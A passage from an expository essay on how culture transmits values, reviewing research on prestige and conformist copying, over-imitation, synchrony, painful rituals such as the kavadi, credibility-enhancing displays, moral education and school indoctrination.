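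Heyes thinks older children and adults do have special rules for choosing whom to learn from, but get them from their culture. Someone has to tell a child that doctors know about bodies and mechanics know about cars. In one experiment, adults with degrees in the humanities or social sciences judged a piece of research to be better if its summary contained an irrelevant equation. Graduates in mathematics and science did not, presumably because they could see the equation was nonsense. If Heyes is right, people learn from their culture whom to admire as well as what to value.

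### Following prestige in a quiz

Adults seem to treat prestige as a substitute for better information. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had 269 people take an online quiz in groups of up to ten. The quiz had 100 questions with two possible answers each, and on any question a player could choose "Ask Someone Else" and take another player's answer. During the first 40 questions, players who chose this option saw each other's scores in some groups and only meaningless player numbers in others.

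For the last 60 questions, players who wanted to copy had to choose which of two facts to see about the others. One group had copied from high scorers in the first round and could now see either player numbers or how often each person had been copied. They clearly preferred the second, which was now a sign of success. Players who had only meaningless numbers to guide them in the first round had no clear preference. When players could choose between seeing how often others had been copied and seeing their actual scores, they preferred the scores.

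These results fit Henrich and Gil-White's theory well, but other experiments do not. In an earlier study by Atkisson and colleagues, adults designing an object on a computer relied on how long others had supposedly looked at each person's work as often as they relied on that person's score, even though the viewing times were made up. In the quiz, players copied on only 9% to 15% of the later questions, and 68 of the 225 who finished never copied. The players also all wanted the same thing, a high score, so the quiz shows how people choose sources of information but can't show whether they come to want what an admired person wants.

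### Majority and prestige among Himba mothers

Hagen and Scelza (2020), in *Adoption of outgroup norms provides evidence for social transmission*, compared the two biases where much more was at stake. The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in north-west Namibia, where about 55 of every 1,000 newborns die within a month. Women have traditionally given birth at home with their mothers as midwives. Health workers now visit and urge them to give birth in hospital, breastfeed right after birth and use contraception.

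Hagen and Scelza interviewed 100 women who had given birth in the past two years. For each of eight practices, they asked what the woman preferred, what she planned for her next birth, what she had done last time and what she thought most Himba women preferred. To measure prestige, they showed each woman drawings of two Himba women. One wore traditional dress and kept livestock. The other wore western clothes, had a salaried job in town and followed medical advice. They then asked which of the two she would rather be like, and which she would want her daughter to be like.

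The women's beliefs about what most others preferred predicted their answers far better than prestige, schooling, wealth or living near town did. The table gives the model's estimate of how likely a woman was to favour a medical recommendation, depending on that belief.

| | If she thinks most prefer the traditional practice | If she thinks most prefer the medical one |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the recommendation | 28% | 75% |
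| Plans to follow it | 41% | 74% |
| Followed it at her last birth | 44% | 63% |

About half of the women found the woman in Western clothes prestigious, but they were no more likely than the other women to adopt medical advice.

The figures show that a woman's preferences correlate with what she believes about other women, but they are weaker evidence that one causes the other. A mother who likes the idea of a hospital birth may assume that her neighbours do too, or the same nurse may have persuaded them all. Hagen and Scelza also admit that random copying could explain five of the eight practices, because about as many women preferred the medical option as had already used it. Hospital birth is the best candidate for conformist transmission, because 47% of the women had given birth in hospital the last time and 85% now preferred to. If conformity explains this increase, the women must have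 been following what others wanted, since most had not yet given birth in hospital.

The study probably also understates the influence of prestige. It began after many of the new practices had become common, but admired women may have mattered most when the practices were still rare. In 2010, only 3 of 118 women had given birth in hospital. Also, a Himba woman might ignore a stranger in western clothes but copy a respected aunt in traditional dress who went to hospital.

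All the mothers presumably wanted a healthy baby, whichever practice they chose. Many still wanted to wear the *oruhai*, a necklace they believe keeps the umbilical cord from wrapping around the baby's neck. The majority's influence may therefore have changed the mothers' ideas about how to protect a child without changing how much they cared about the child.

### Whom to find attractive

Sexual attraction is a better test of whether a majority can set the target of a drive, because being attracted to someone is not usually a means to something else. The drive is clearly innate, at least in animals that mate without being taught. If other animals' choices change whom an animal finds attractive, then its genes don't fully determine the target.

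Étienne Danchin and colleagues found conformist copying in fruit flies. Young females watched other females mate with males of two colours. When most of the females they watched chose one colour, the watchers later preferred males of that colour, though some ignored the majority. A majority of 60% influenced them as much as one of 100%, so their response was much more sharply conformist than Boyd and Richerson's formula allows.

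Neither colour was better, so the flies had learned an arbitrary preference. They presumably had no reputation to protect and no wish to please anyone, so approval can't be the only way others redirect a drive, at least in flies.

Nöbel and colleagues suggest why such a bias might evolve. Suppose that, by chance, most females in one place prefer green males. A female newcomer who mates with a pink male will have pink sons, whom few local females want, so she will have fewer grandchildren than a newcomer who adopts the local taste. In their simulations, this advantage alone could make conformist females spread, as long as not too many animals moved between groups. With too much movement, the groups no longer kept separate tastes for a newcomer to learn.

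There isn't good evidence that this applies to human fashions in beauty. Nöbel and colleagues found that the fruit fly study is the only clear case of conformity in mate choice in any animal, including humans. Females of many species copy each other's choice of mate, but most experiments show them only one other female, so there is no majority to follow. Zaki and colleagues' experiment with ratings of faces showed social influence on attraction, but not that people followed the majority disproportionately.

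### How useless and harmful targets spread

Neither bias requires the copied behavior to be beneficial. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, only the share of people who do something matters, so conformity can preserve a harmful practice as easily as a helpful one. Economists use the example of two neighboring restaurants to explain how a worse option can become popular. The first few customers happen to pick the worse restaurant. Everyone who arrives later sees one full restaurant and one empty one, reasonably concludes that the full one is better, and goes in. Laboratory experiments have produced the same kind of cascade.

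A published review could stop people from copying a poor method, and individual experience can do the same. Wild great tits had a traditional way of opening a puzzle box. When experimenters changed the rewards, some birds discovered that another method now gave a better reward, and conformity then helped to spread the new method. But this only works if someone notices that one method gives better results, which is hard for the Kantu farmers who follow bird omens.

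When learners copy prestigious people, early luck can decide who becomes influential. In Egozi and Ram's model, learners choose one after another, weighing how successful a person seems and how many learners have already chosen him. If two fishermen are equally good and learners give both considerations equal weight, the first learner is equally likely to choose either man. The second chooses the same man with a probability of 2/3, because he now has a follower. If the second learner does choose him, the third does so with a probability of 3/4. One man may end up teaching most of the village because the first few learners happened to choose him.

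Egozi and Ram compare copying success to natural selection and copying prestige to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Copying prestige doesn't favour bad habits on average, but it makes the outcome depend more on chance and arrive sooner. Boyd and Richerson described a worse possibility, in which the sign of success becomes more and more exaggerated. Suppose people admire farmers who grow big yams, and learners copy both the growing of big yams and the admiration for them. Each generation may then grow bigger yams than the last, long after the extra size has stopped being worth the work.

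Skill can limit such errors only where people can see it. The three best players in Brand and colleagues' quiz each scored over 90%, but they were all in groups that could not see anyone's score, and other players copied them only two, three and five times. Villagers can compare fishermen by their catch but have no similar way to find out whose idea of honour is better, so an admired man's views on honour may spread with much less checking than his fishing methods.

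## Ritual and costly displays of belief

Many practices, like ideas of honour, produce nothing tangible, and rituals are the clearest examples. A ritual is a sequence of actions that people must perform exactly, even though its steps have no evident causal purpose. For instance, a family might light eight candles from left to right on a festival evening, and if a daughter starts from the wrong end, her grandmother makes her begin again.

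She would not do that if lighting them from the left were only a habit. A useful technique may need as much precision as a ritual, but a baker who weighs her flour to the gram can say what would happen to the bread if she didn't, and she would change her method if she found a better one. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* also contrasts rituals with practical group work. When villagers dig a well together, digging is only a means of getting water, but in a ritual, acting together is itself the benefit to the group.

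People can practise a technique as if it were a ritual. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in cornmeal. The ash releases the corn's niacin, and people who live on corn prepared without ash can get pellagra, a serious disease. Yet Henrich (2023) recounts in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that when researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. A daughter who skipped every step whose purpose she couldn't see might have made her family ill.

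### Copying steps that do nothing

Children readily copy needless steps, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. It first appears between 18 months and three years and increases through childhood, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

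The best-known experiment compares children with chimpanzees. A demonstrator gets a reward out of a box using several actions, some of which contribute nothing. If the box is opaque, an onlooker can't tell which actions matter, and chimpanzees copy all of them about as often as children do. If the box is see-through, the onlooker can see which actions are needless. Chimpanzees then tend to copy only the actions that work, but children still copy the others too, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. The chimpanzees' approach gets the reward more efficiently, but the children's would be safer when a step matters for reasons the learner can't see, such as adding wood ash in cooking.

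Researchers disagree about why children copy needless actions. One explanation in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* is that children mistakenly think the actions help open the box. A see-through box makes this mistake less likely, but a young child may still assume that an adult wouldn't bother with a useless action. Alternatively, children may take the whole sequence as a rule about how people should open the box. If so, they should object when someone else skips a step, as three-year-olds did when Max the puppet played a game wrongly.

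Over-imitation is common in many societies, but its strength varies. Mark Nielsen and colleagues found that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia, aged two to six, copied needless actions as often as preschoolers in Brisbane did. Berl and Hewlett (2015) objected in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* that all the non-Western groups studied so far had a long history of close contact with Western cultures, so they tested Aka foragers and Ngandu farmers in the rainforest of the Central African Republic. Aka children aged four to seven over-imitated far less than Ngandu children of the same age, and less than Aka adults. People in all three groups were still more likely to copy the needless actions than to skip them, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* Upbringing seems to affect how faithfully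 children copy, although all of these studies used puzzle boxes, which are very different from rituals such as festivals.

Over-imitation can explain how a girl learns to light the candles from left to right, but not why she might come to love the festival or feel loyal to everyone who lights candles that way.

### Moving in time

Armies still train recruits by marching in step, although marching into battle that way has been close to suicidal since the invention of the machine gun. The historian William McNeill thought that moving in rhythm with others bonds people. If so, drill and dance could direct the innate need for attachment towards a regiment or a congregation.

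One proposed mechanism is a confusion between self and other. When a woman claps, she sees and feels her hands meet at the moment she expected, so her brain treats them as her own. If her neighbour claps at the same instant, the neighbour's hands fit the prediction too, and the boundary between the two women blurs. Another possibility is conditioned reinforcement with a person as the cue. Idil Kokal and colleagues found that drumming in time with a partner activated the caudate, part of the brain's reward system. The more active it was, the more people later helped the partner. The partner may have gained value by being there when the drumming felt good, but the experiment had only 18 participants.

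For *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), Wiltermuth and Heath sent 30 people on walks around a campus in groups of three, some walking in step and others normally. The groups then played a game in which each player secretly chose a number from 1 to 7. If all three chose 7, each earned $7.80, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.60. Choosing 1 guaranteed $4.20, so choosing a high number showed trust that the others would do the same. In the first round, people who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average, and the others chose 3.6. The two groups did not differ significantly in later rounds.

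Another of their experiments tested whether people would make sacrifices for their group, not just trust it, by setting self-interest against the group's interest. The 105 participants, all living in the United States, listened to "O Canada" through headphones. Some groups sang in time, with or without moving plastic cups to the music. In other groups, each person heard the anthem at a different speed, so they sang and moved out of time. A control group read the words silently. All the groups then played five rounds of a game like Fehr and Gächter's, but without punishment. Each player had ten tokens a round, and a token was worth 50 cents to her if she kept it or 25 cents to each of the three players if she contributed it.

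People who had sung in time earned $6.49 on average, compared with $5.79 for those who had sung out of time and $5.96 for the silent readers. Contributions in such games usually fall from round to round, but they held steady in the groups that had sung in time. Moving the cups made no difference, so large movements were not necessary. Singing in time also did not make people happier, which counts against the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that shared excitement is what bonds people.

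The main weakness of the experiments on synchrony is that the experimenters often knew which groups were acting in time, and may have treated them more warmly without meaning to. *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) combined 60 experiments. On average, synchrony improved people's attitudes to each other by 0.49 standard deviations and their helping or cooperation by 0.45. But in the nine experiments that measured behaviour and didn't tell the experimenter which groups were in time, the effect on behaviour could not be distinguished from zero. The effect on attitudes was smaller when experimenters didn't know, but it remained.

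Participants may have expectations too. In *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) described the campus walk to 216 people who had not taken part and asked how the walkers would feel. They predicted that people who walked in step would feel more connected and trusting but no happier, which is what Wiltermuth and Heath had found. Atwood and colleagues also report that Schachner and Garvin twice repeated the synchrony task from the token experiment with blind experimenters and found that synchrony did not increase cooperation or trust.

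Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, reply that people may expect synchrony to bond them because it does. They cite an experiment in which 14-month-olds were more helpful after bouncing in time with an adult, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping test. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition. Participants felt closer to figures that moved in time with them, but the experiment's newer measures showed no effect. The infant studies are the best answer to Atwood and colleagues, because babies are unlikely to have expectations about an experiment's results. Moving together probably does make people feel closer, but it is much less certain that it makes adults give up anything for each other.

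In one experiment, the babies extended their helpfulness to a second adult only if she had seemed to be a friend of the one who bounced in time. *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026) suggests that in cases like this people learn something about particular partners. A drummer who keeps her part going when her neighbour stumbles shows that others can depend on her, and they may cooperate more with her than with the neighbour. This is still only a proposal. If it is right, people would learn from music whom to trust, and the group as a whole would be less important as a target.

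Attachment to fellow marchers could also change what a person values, since people want the approval of those they like. The review *How moving together binds us together* (2019) argues that moving together makes people more willing to adopt a group's ideology without thinking critically. Tourunen, Tschacher and colleagues (2026), in *New horizons in human bonds*, note that researchers have also linked synchrony to obeying orders to do destructive things. But this obedience may not reflect a change in values, since a soldier who obeys a cruel order after an hour of drill may only be complying.

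### Suffering together

Some anthropologists think painful rituals bond people most. Harvey Whitehouse explains this through identity fusion, a visceral feeling of being one with a group, a person or an idea. On his account, people who go through something terrible make it part of who they are. Others who went through the same thing then seem to share that part of them, much as relatives share blood, and can inspire the same kind of loyalty. People who feel strongly fused with a group are more willing to say they would fight and die for it.

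Whitehouse and others have found links between shared suffering and fusion among Libyan insurgents and Brazilian football hooligans. However, most such studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether suffering produced loyalty or loyal people exposed themselves to suffering.

Disasters avoid part of this problem, because people don't volunteer for them. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 people in Spain over six years, asking them to rate statements such as "I am one with my country" from 0 to 6. They also surveyed 1,479 people in Ukraine, who moved a small circle representing themselves towards a larger one representing Ukraine or democracy. The scale ran from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

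| What people felt fused with | Before | At the height of the crisis | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (scale 0–6) | 2.31 (2019) | 2.72 (2020, pandemic) | 2.21 (2022) |
| Ukraine (scale 0–1) | 0.71 | 0.89 (first Russian offensive) | 0.72 (eight months later) |
| Democracy, in Ukraine (scale 0–1) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The figures for democracy suggest that shared suffering can strengthen attachment to an abstract value as well as to people. But the increase did not last, even though the war continued. Bautista and colleagues also asked 423 Spanish students to write about either the worst months of the pandemic or a recent trip to work or school. Those who wrote about the pandemic scored 2.59 for fusion with Spain, and the others scored 2.37, so part of the rise seems to come from thinking about the suffering.

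Each survey questioned different people, and neither country's sample was representative. Other things, such as government actions, also changed during the crises. Bautista and colleagues acknowledge that an average of 2.72 out of 6 may reflect a weak tie to Spain rather than fusion as the theory describes it. A pandemic is also not a ritual. A national funeral is closer to one, and *How shared suffering bonded Britons witnessing the Queen's funeral* reports a survey of 1,632 members of the British public. People who had felt intense sadness during the funeral were more fused and pledged more to a monarchist charity, but people who were already devoted monarchists would presumably have felt sadder.

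### Hooks, skewers and donations

The best-known field study of a painful ritual was done in Mauritius, where Tamil Hindus honour the god Murugan at the festival of Thaipusam. After ten days of fasting and prayer, some perform the *kavadi*. They pierce their bodies with needles and skewers, carry heavy bamboo structures, and drag carts by hooks in their skin for over four hours. Then they climb barefoot to the temple.

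The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues studied this ritual in 2013, along with a much milder one of singing and prayer. According to Aarhus University, only 19 of the 86 men in their sample had performed the kavadi. Others had walked beside the performers. Each man received ten 20-rupee coins, roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker, for filling in a questionnaire, and could then donate some of the money anonymously. UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* reports that both the performers and those who walked beside them gave over twice as much as the men who had only sung and prayed. Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) adds that donations rose with the amount of pain that men reported, and that men at the kavadi were more likely to describe themselves as Mauritian than as Hindu.

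The study's main weakness is that the men chose which ritual to attend. Men willing to drag a cart by hooks in their backs for Murugan may well have been more generous to his temple even before the ritual. The link between pain and giving does not remove this problem, because the most devoted men may also have chosen the most skewers. The men who walked beside the performers were not a neutral comparison either, since they were often relatives and had performed the kavadi themselves in earlier years.

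It is also unclear what the performers want. Many perform the kavadi because they vowed to in return for Murugan's help, perhaps with a chronic illness, or to thank him for past help. A man who performs it to be cured has an ordinary desire to get well and an unusual belief about how to do so, much like someone who takes willow bark.

### Why an impostor would stay away

A painful ritual may also be what biologists call a costly signal, a display that only those with a certain quality can manage or find worthwhile. On this account, a man who endures the kavadi shows his community that he is committed and can be trusted. But a selfish man could also endure the hooks once and then exploit everyone's trust.

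Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, propose that impostors stay away because they don't expect the benefits that believers do. Suppose the ritual's burden is 8 on some scale and the trust it earns is worth 5. An impostor who wants only the trust would lose 3 by taking part. A believer who also expects the Hindu god Murugan to heal his mother, which is worth 6 to him, would gain 3.

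In one study, 369 people in Mauritius imagined performing either the kavadi or a strenuous hike with a heavy backpack. Compared with Christians, Tamils expected the kavadi to require more time and money but less pain and effort, and to bring greater benefits. This fits the proposal that believers differ from outsiders mainly in what they expect to gain. But the participants only imagined taking part, and Christians who respect the kavadi are not the same as impostors within the Tamil community.

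### Paying for what one says

Onlookers can use costly signals to judge whether to trust the performer. In 2009, Henrich proposed that costly acts can also lead onlookers to share the performer's beliefs. People can easily mislead others with words. A father can tell his daughter that honesty matters and then lie about her age to get a cheaper train ticket. If he instead pays the full fare when he could easily have lied, he gives her what Henrich calls a credibility-enhancing display, an act that would make little sense if he didn't believe what he said. Henrich thinks natural selection favoured learners who looked for such acts, because these learners were harder to manipulate.

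This could matter a great deal for values that nobody can test by their results. A child can't see whether Murugan exists or whether honour is worth dying for, but she can see what adults will give up for them. Prestige bias would lead her to attend to certain people, and credibility-enhancing displays would help her judge which of their professed values to take seriously.

Henrich's idea fits the kavadi donations, since men who only walked beside the performers were also generous. It fits a later field experiment better. *The effects of extreme rituals on moral behavior* measured honesty with a die-roll task and found that an extreme ritual made observers more honest but not performers. If suffering itself made people behave better, the performers should have changed most.

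There are other explanations, however. The performers may have felt that they had already done enough for their god. The observers may have shared some of the ordeal, because relatives watching a fire-walking ritual show bodily arousal that rises and falls with the walkers'. An observer who becomes more honest for an afternoon has not necessarily adopted a belief. A better test would have children hear two adults praise the same unfamiliar value, with only one of them giving something up for it. Experimenters could then see which children later gave something up for that value when alone.

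Making a sacrifice for a belief is at best evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. People have made great sacrifices for false cures and cruel causes, so a learner who relies on such displays is protected from hypocrites but can still be misled by fanatics.

### An initiation that hurts

In some societies, older men take boys away from their mothers, frighten them and cut their skin. Xygalatas suggests that research on ritual suffering could also help explain fraternity ordeals and gang initiations. Initiates often end up devoted to the people who hurt them, which is puzzling because simple conditioning should make a boy dread an elder's face if he sees it just before each cut. Byrnes's account of how a friend comes to seem like an enemy predicts anger as well.

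Shared suffering explains part of this, because the boys go through the ordeal together and may bond with each other. It less easily explains their devotion to the elders. When Ukrainians suffered together in the first months of the war, their attachment to Ukraine rose, but nobody would expect them to have become attached to the Russian army. Unlike an invading army, the elders once went through the same ordeal. Their scars mark them as fellow sufferers and show the boys that they thought manhood worth the pain.

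The ordeal also differs in how it ends. The elders who cut the boy also stop, feed him and welcome him as a man, so he comes to associate their faces with relief and approval as well as pain. If he already admired them, as boys often admire older boys and men, Approval Reward could make this welcome one of the best moments of his life.

Psychologists also suggest that people who have suffered to join a group persuade themselves that it was worth it. This explanation, called effort justification, works well for a student who chose to join a fraternity, but less well for a boy whose uncles carried him off, because the boy made no decision to justify.

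These explanations have different implications for the years afterwards. In Spain and Ukraine, the extra attachment faded within months or a couple of years, which suggests that one terrible week would not keep a man loyal to his elders for life. The elders could keep renewing the bond through their approval if they go on treating him as one of them. If they cut him and then ignored him, he might stay close to the other boys and come to hate the elders.

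## Moral education and schooling

The elders who cut a boy and then welcome him are deliberately trying to change what he cares about. Most parents and teachers do this more gently. Suppose a father wants his son to stop lying about things he has broken. He can teach a rule, such as "We don't lie in this family". He can give a reason, explaining that the boy's sister lost her pocket money when she was wrongly blamed for breaking a vase. He can train a habit by asking every evening whether anything went wrong and thanking the boy for an honest answer. Or he can set an example by admitting it when he dents a neighbour's car.

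Each method has a weakness. A boy who knows only the rule may think it doesn't cover keeping quiet. A habit that depends on thanks may fade once the thanks stop, as acquired incentives usually do. The father's example works only if the boy notices it, and a boy who accepts the reason may still lie when he is frightened. Most adults combine the methods, so it is hard to tell which worked. Developers of language models similarly choose whether to train a model on good examples alone or to add the reasons for them.

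### Hoffman's three kinds of discipline

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that children's moral motives form largely in the moments after they do harm. Suppose a four-year-old girl knocks over another child's tower. Her mother might shout, threaten her or take away a toy, which Hoffman called power assertion. In love withdrawal, the mother turns away, refuses to speak or says she doesn't like girls who do such things. In induction, she explains the harm: "He's crying because he worked hard on that tower and you knocked it down."

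Hoffman expected these methods to differ in what the girl thinks about while she is upset. She won't listen unless her mother puts some pressure on her, but too much pressure makes her think about herself. After a threat she thinks about the punishment, and after love withdrawal she thinks about losing her mother. Induction directs her attention to the boy's tears. Hoffman believed that children are innately disposed to feel distress at the sight of another person's distress. Once the girl also understands that she caused the tears, her distress becomes guilt. After many such episodes, just thinking about knocking something over makes her feel some of that guilt. Hoffman added that children remember what a parent explained better than they remember who explained it, so the rule eventually feels like their own.

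Genes cannot specify honesty, but his theory suggests that they might still supply sympathy, which a parent can link to lying by getting a child to think about his lie while he looks at his sister's face. The parent's explanation matters because the child can't tell from a sad face alone what he did wrong. This method, called induction, needs a victim, so it fits rules against hurting people much better than rules about covering your head or stepping over food.

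In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that 12- and 13-year-olds received with signs that they had internalized moral rules, such as guilt. Middle-class children showed more of these signs if their mothers often used induction and seldom used power assertion. Love withdrawal made little difference, and in working-class families there were few clear links. These correlations fit the theory, but children may also influence how they are disciplined, since a child who feels sorry easily is easier to reason with. Genes that parents share with their children could also explain some of the correlations, a problem that twin studies try to solve.

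### Kohlberg and the gap between reasoning and conduct

Another psychologist, Lawrence Kohlberg, hoped to improve children's conduct by improving their moral reasoning. He told them about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who cannot afford the only drug that might save her, and asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg scored their reasons rather than their answers, and arranged the reasons in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through pleasing others and upholding the law, to principles of justice.

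His student Moshe Blatt turned such dilemmas into lessons. The teacher asks questions and draws attention to arguments one stage above those most pupils use. A boy might say that Heinz should steal the drug because he needs his wife to look after him. A classmate replies that a good husband would save her even if he gained nothing. If the boy can't answer, he may start to reason as she does. Such discussions often raised pupils' scores, usually by less than a full stage.

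People who reason at the higher stages behave somewhat better on average, but the link is modest. A student can learn to give excellent reasons for returning a lost wallet and still keep one he finds. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, report that studies by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found professional ethicists no better than other professors at answering students' emails, giving to charity or refraining from stealing library books. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, looked for research on how university ethics classes affect conduct and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations. Together they suggested no effect, but he thought they were too few to settle the question.

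Kohlberg later turned to schools where pupils and teachers made the rules together. A pupil there has reasons to keep a rule, and her classmates will also be annoyed if she breaks one she voted for.

### What students buy after a class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for defending vegetarianism, later tested the effect of teaching a single topic. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same for charitable giving. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the meat group would buy less meat, and Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

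Schwitzgebel was wrong. Campus receipts for 495 of the students showed that the meat group bought less meat for at least several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students cut down a little. In the questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

The argument may not have caused the change, because students' opinions hardly predicted what they bought. The correlation was −0.13, where −1 would be a perfect match between disapproving of meat and avoiding it. The film might have upset students instead, or they might have copied their teaching assistants, who were all vegetarians in the meat classes. In their 2023 study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues therefore showed the film in only about half of the classes and used assistants with various diets. The table gives the share of purchases of at least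 $4.99 that contained meat.

| Study | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Charity class | 52% | 52% |
| 2020 | Meat class, optional film | 52% | 45% |
| 2023 | No class on either topic | 52% | 53% |
| 2023 | Meat class without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023 | Meat class with film | 51% | 37% |

The drop without the film could easily be due to chance, although it barely reached statistical significance when Schwitzgebel and colleagues included cheaper purchases. The film affected purchases much more than opinions, which changed about equally in both groups. But a film may not be enough by itself. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments in which a 20-minute documentary changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

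The assistants' diets made no detectable difference to what students bought, but they did seem to influence what students pledged in class. When an assistant revealed she was vegetarian, 31% of her students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, compared with 20% when an assistant revealed he ate meat. In one class, a student stood up and announced her pledge, and others seemed to follow.

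It is unclear how long such effects last. In a similar experiment at Occidental College, economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level within the year. Later, three years of records showed a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of a reversal. None of these studies can show whether students came to like meat less, because students can buy less meat while wanting it as much as before.

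### Seven programmes to build character

The largest American trial of character education had a much broader aim, which was to improve children's character and behaviour. Seven research teams each randomly assigned 10 to 18 primary schools either to adopt a programme or to carry on as before. The trial included 84 schools and 6,660 pupils, according to the official announcement on the blogs The Falcon Project (2010) and Resource Connection (2010). The programmes included Positive Action, Second Step and Love in a Big World (Sparks, 2010, *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education*). Researchers followed the children from third to fifth grade, between 2004 and 2007.

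The results were no better than chance. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in 20 will pass even if a programme does nothing. Ruby and Doolittle (2010), in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, report that 2 of 60 comparisons passed when all seven programmes were combined, and chance alone would have produced about 3. For the separate programmes, 16 of 420 passed, when chance would have produced 21. Nine of those 16 effects were good and seven were bad. Comparisons between children at higher and lower initial risk passed more often than expected by chance, but the evaluation found no improvement for any particular group.

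The trial compared schools that provided more character education with schools that provided somewhat less, so its result doesn't show that moral education is useless. Teachers in the comparison schools reported using many similar activities, though less often, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010). Massetti, one of the investigators, told On Board that schools in Buffalo used common strategies whether or not they were in the programme (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010).

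Some of the same programmes have done better elsewhere. Blueprints, an American register of prevention programmes, rates *Positive Action* as a model programme, meaning that it is well supported. Another of the seven, PATHS, reduced aggression, according to Blueprints, though only one of the 19 studies its reviewers examined met their standards. That study randomly assigned 56 schools in Zurich and followed children from about age seven to 15. A WestEd evaluation of Second Step, on the programme's own website, found fewer out-of-school suspensions, but in-school suspensions and how often teachers sent children to the office did not change significantly. Suspensions are an awkward measure of character because they depend on the head teacher as well as the child.

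### New politics textbooks in China

Governments have often tried to shape children's political loyalties through school. It is usually hard to tell whether they succeeded, because new textbooks tend to coincide with a new regime or a war. A Chinese reform avoided much of this problem because provinces switched to new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started school one year apart could therefore study different books.

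In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They compared the first students to use the new textbooks with slightly older students from the same province, and subtracted the change over the same years in provinces that had not switched. The new textbooks shifted several attitudes by about 10–20% of a standard deviation. Students who had used them trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

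Cantoni and colleagues also estimated the persuasion rate, the share of students persuaded by the new books among those who would not otherwise have agreed with them. For example, if 60 of 100 students would have trusted officials anyway and the new books raise this to 64, the books have persuaded 4 of the other 40, a rate of 10%. The median rate across all the questions was 8%. The rate depends on what students would have thought under the old books, which nobody can observe. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) re-examines how Cantoni and colleagues estimated it.

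The students were probably not just repeating exam answers, because they had already left school and the books did not raise their trust in banks, charities or people in general. But trusting officials more is mainly a change of belief. A student may want honest government as much as before and now think she has it. The books were less successful where they aimed to change more than beliefs. Students did not feel significantly more Chinese, and they became, if anything, less willing to put the environment first. They invested less in stocks and bonds, but their political activity hardly changed, perhaps because they had few chances to take part in politics.

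Other reforms offer evidence about pupils' later lives, but little about their values. Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska (2024), in *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school*, studied a Polish reform that removed communist indoctrination but left the rest of the curriculum unchanged. Fifty years later, the pupils it affected were 1.69 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force, according to LSE (2024). The researchers suspect that these pupils had a stronger sense of independence from authority, but they measured only education and work. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) reports that compulsory courses on the constitution in Colombia had no detectable effect on religious attendance or right-wing views some two decades later, though such courses would not necessarily change either.

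### Children who grew up under the Nazis

The strongest evidence that an upbringing can leave lasting hatred comes from Germany. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three hostile statements, such as that Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of people born in the 1930s qualified, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. People born before 1920 were less likely to qualify, so old age doesn't explain the difference well.

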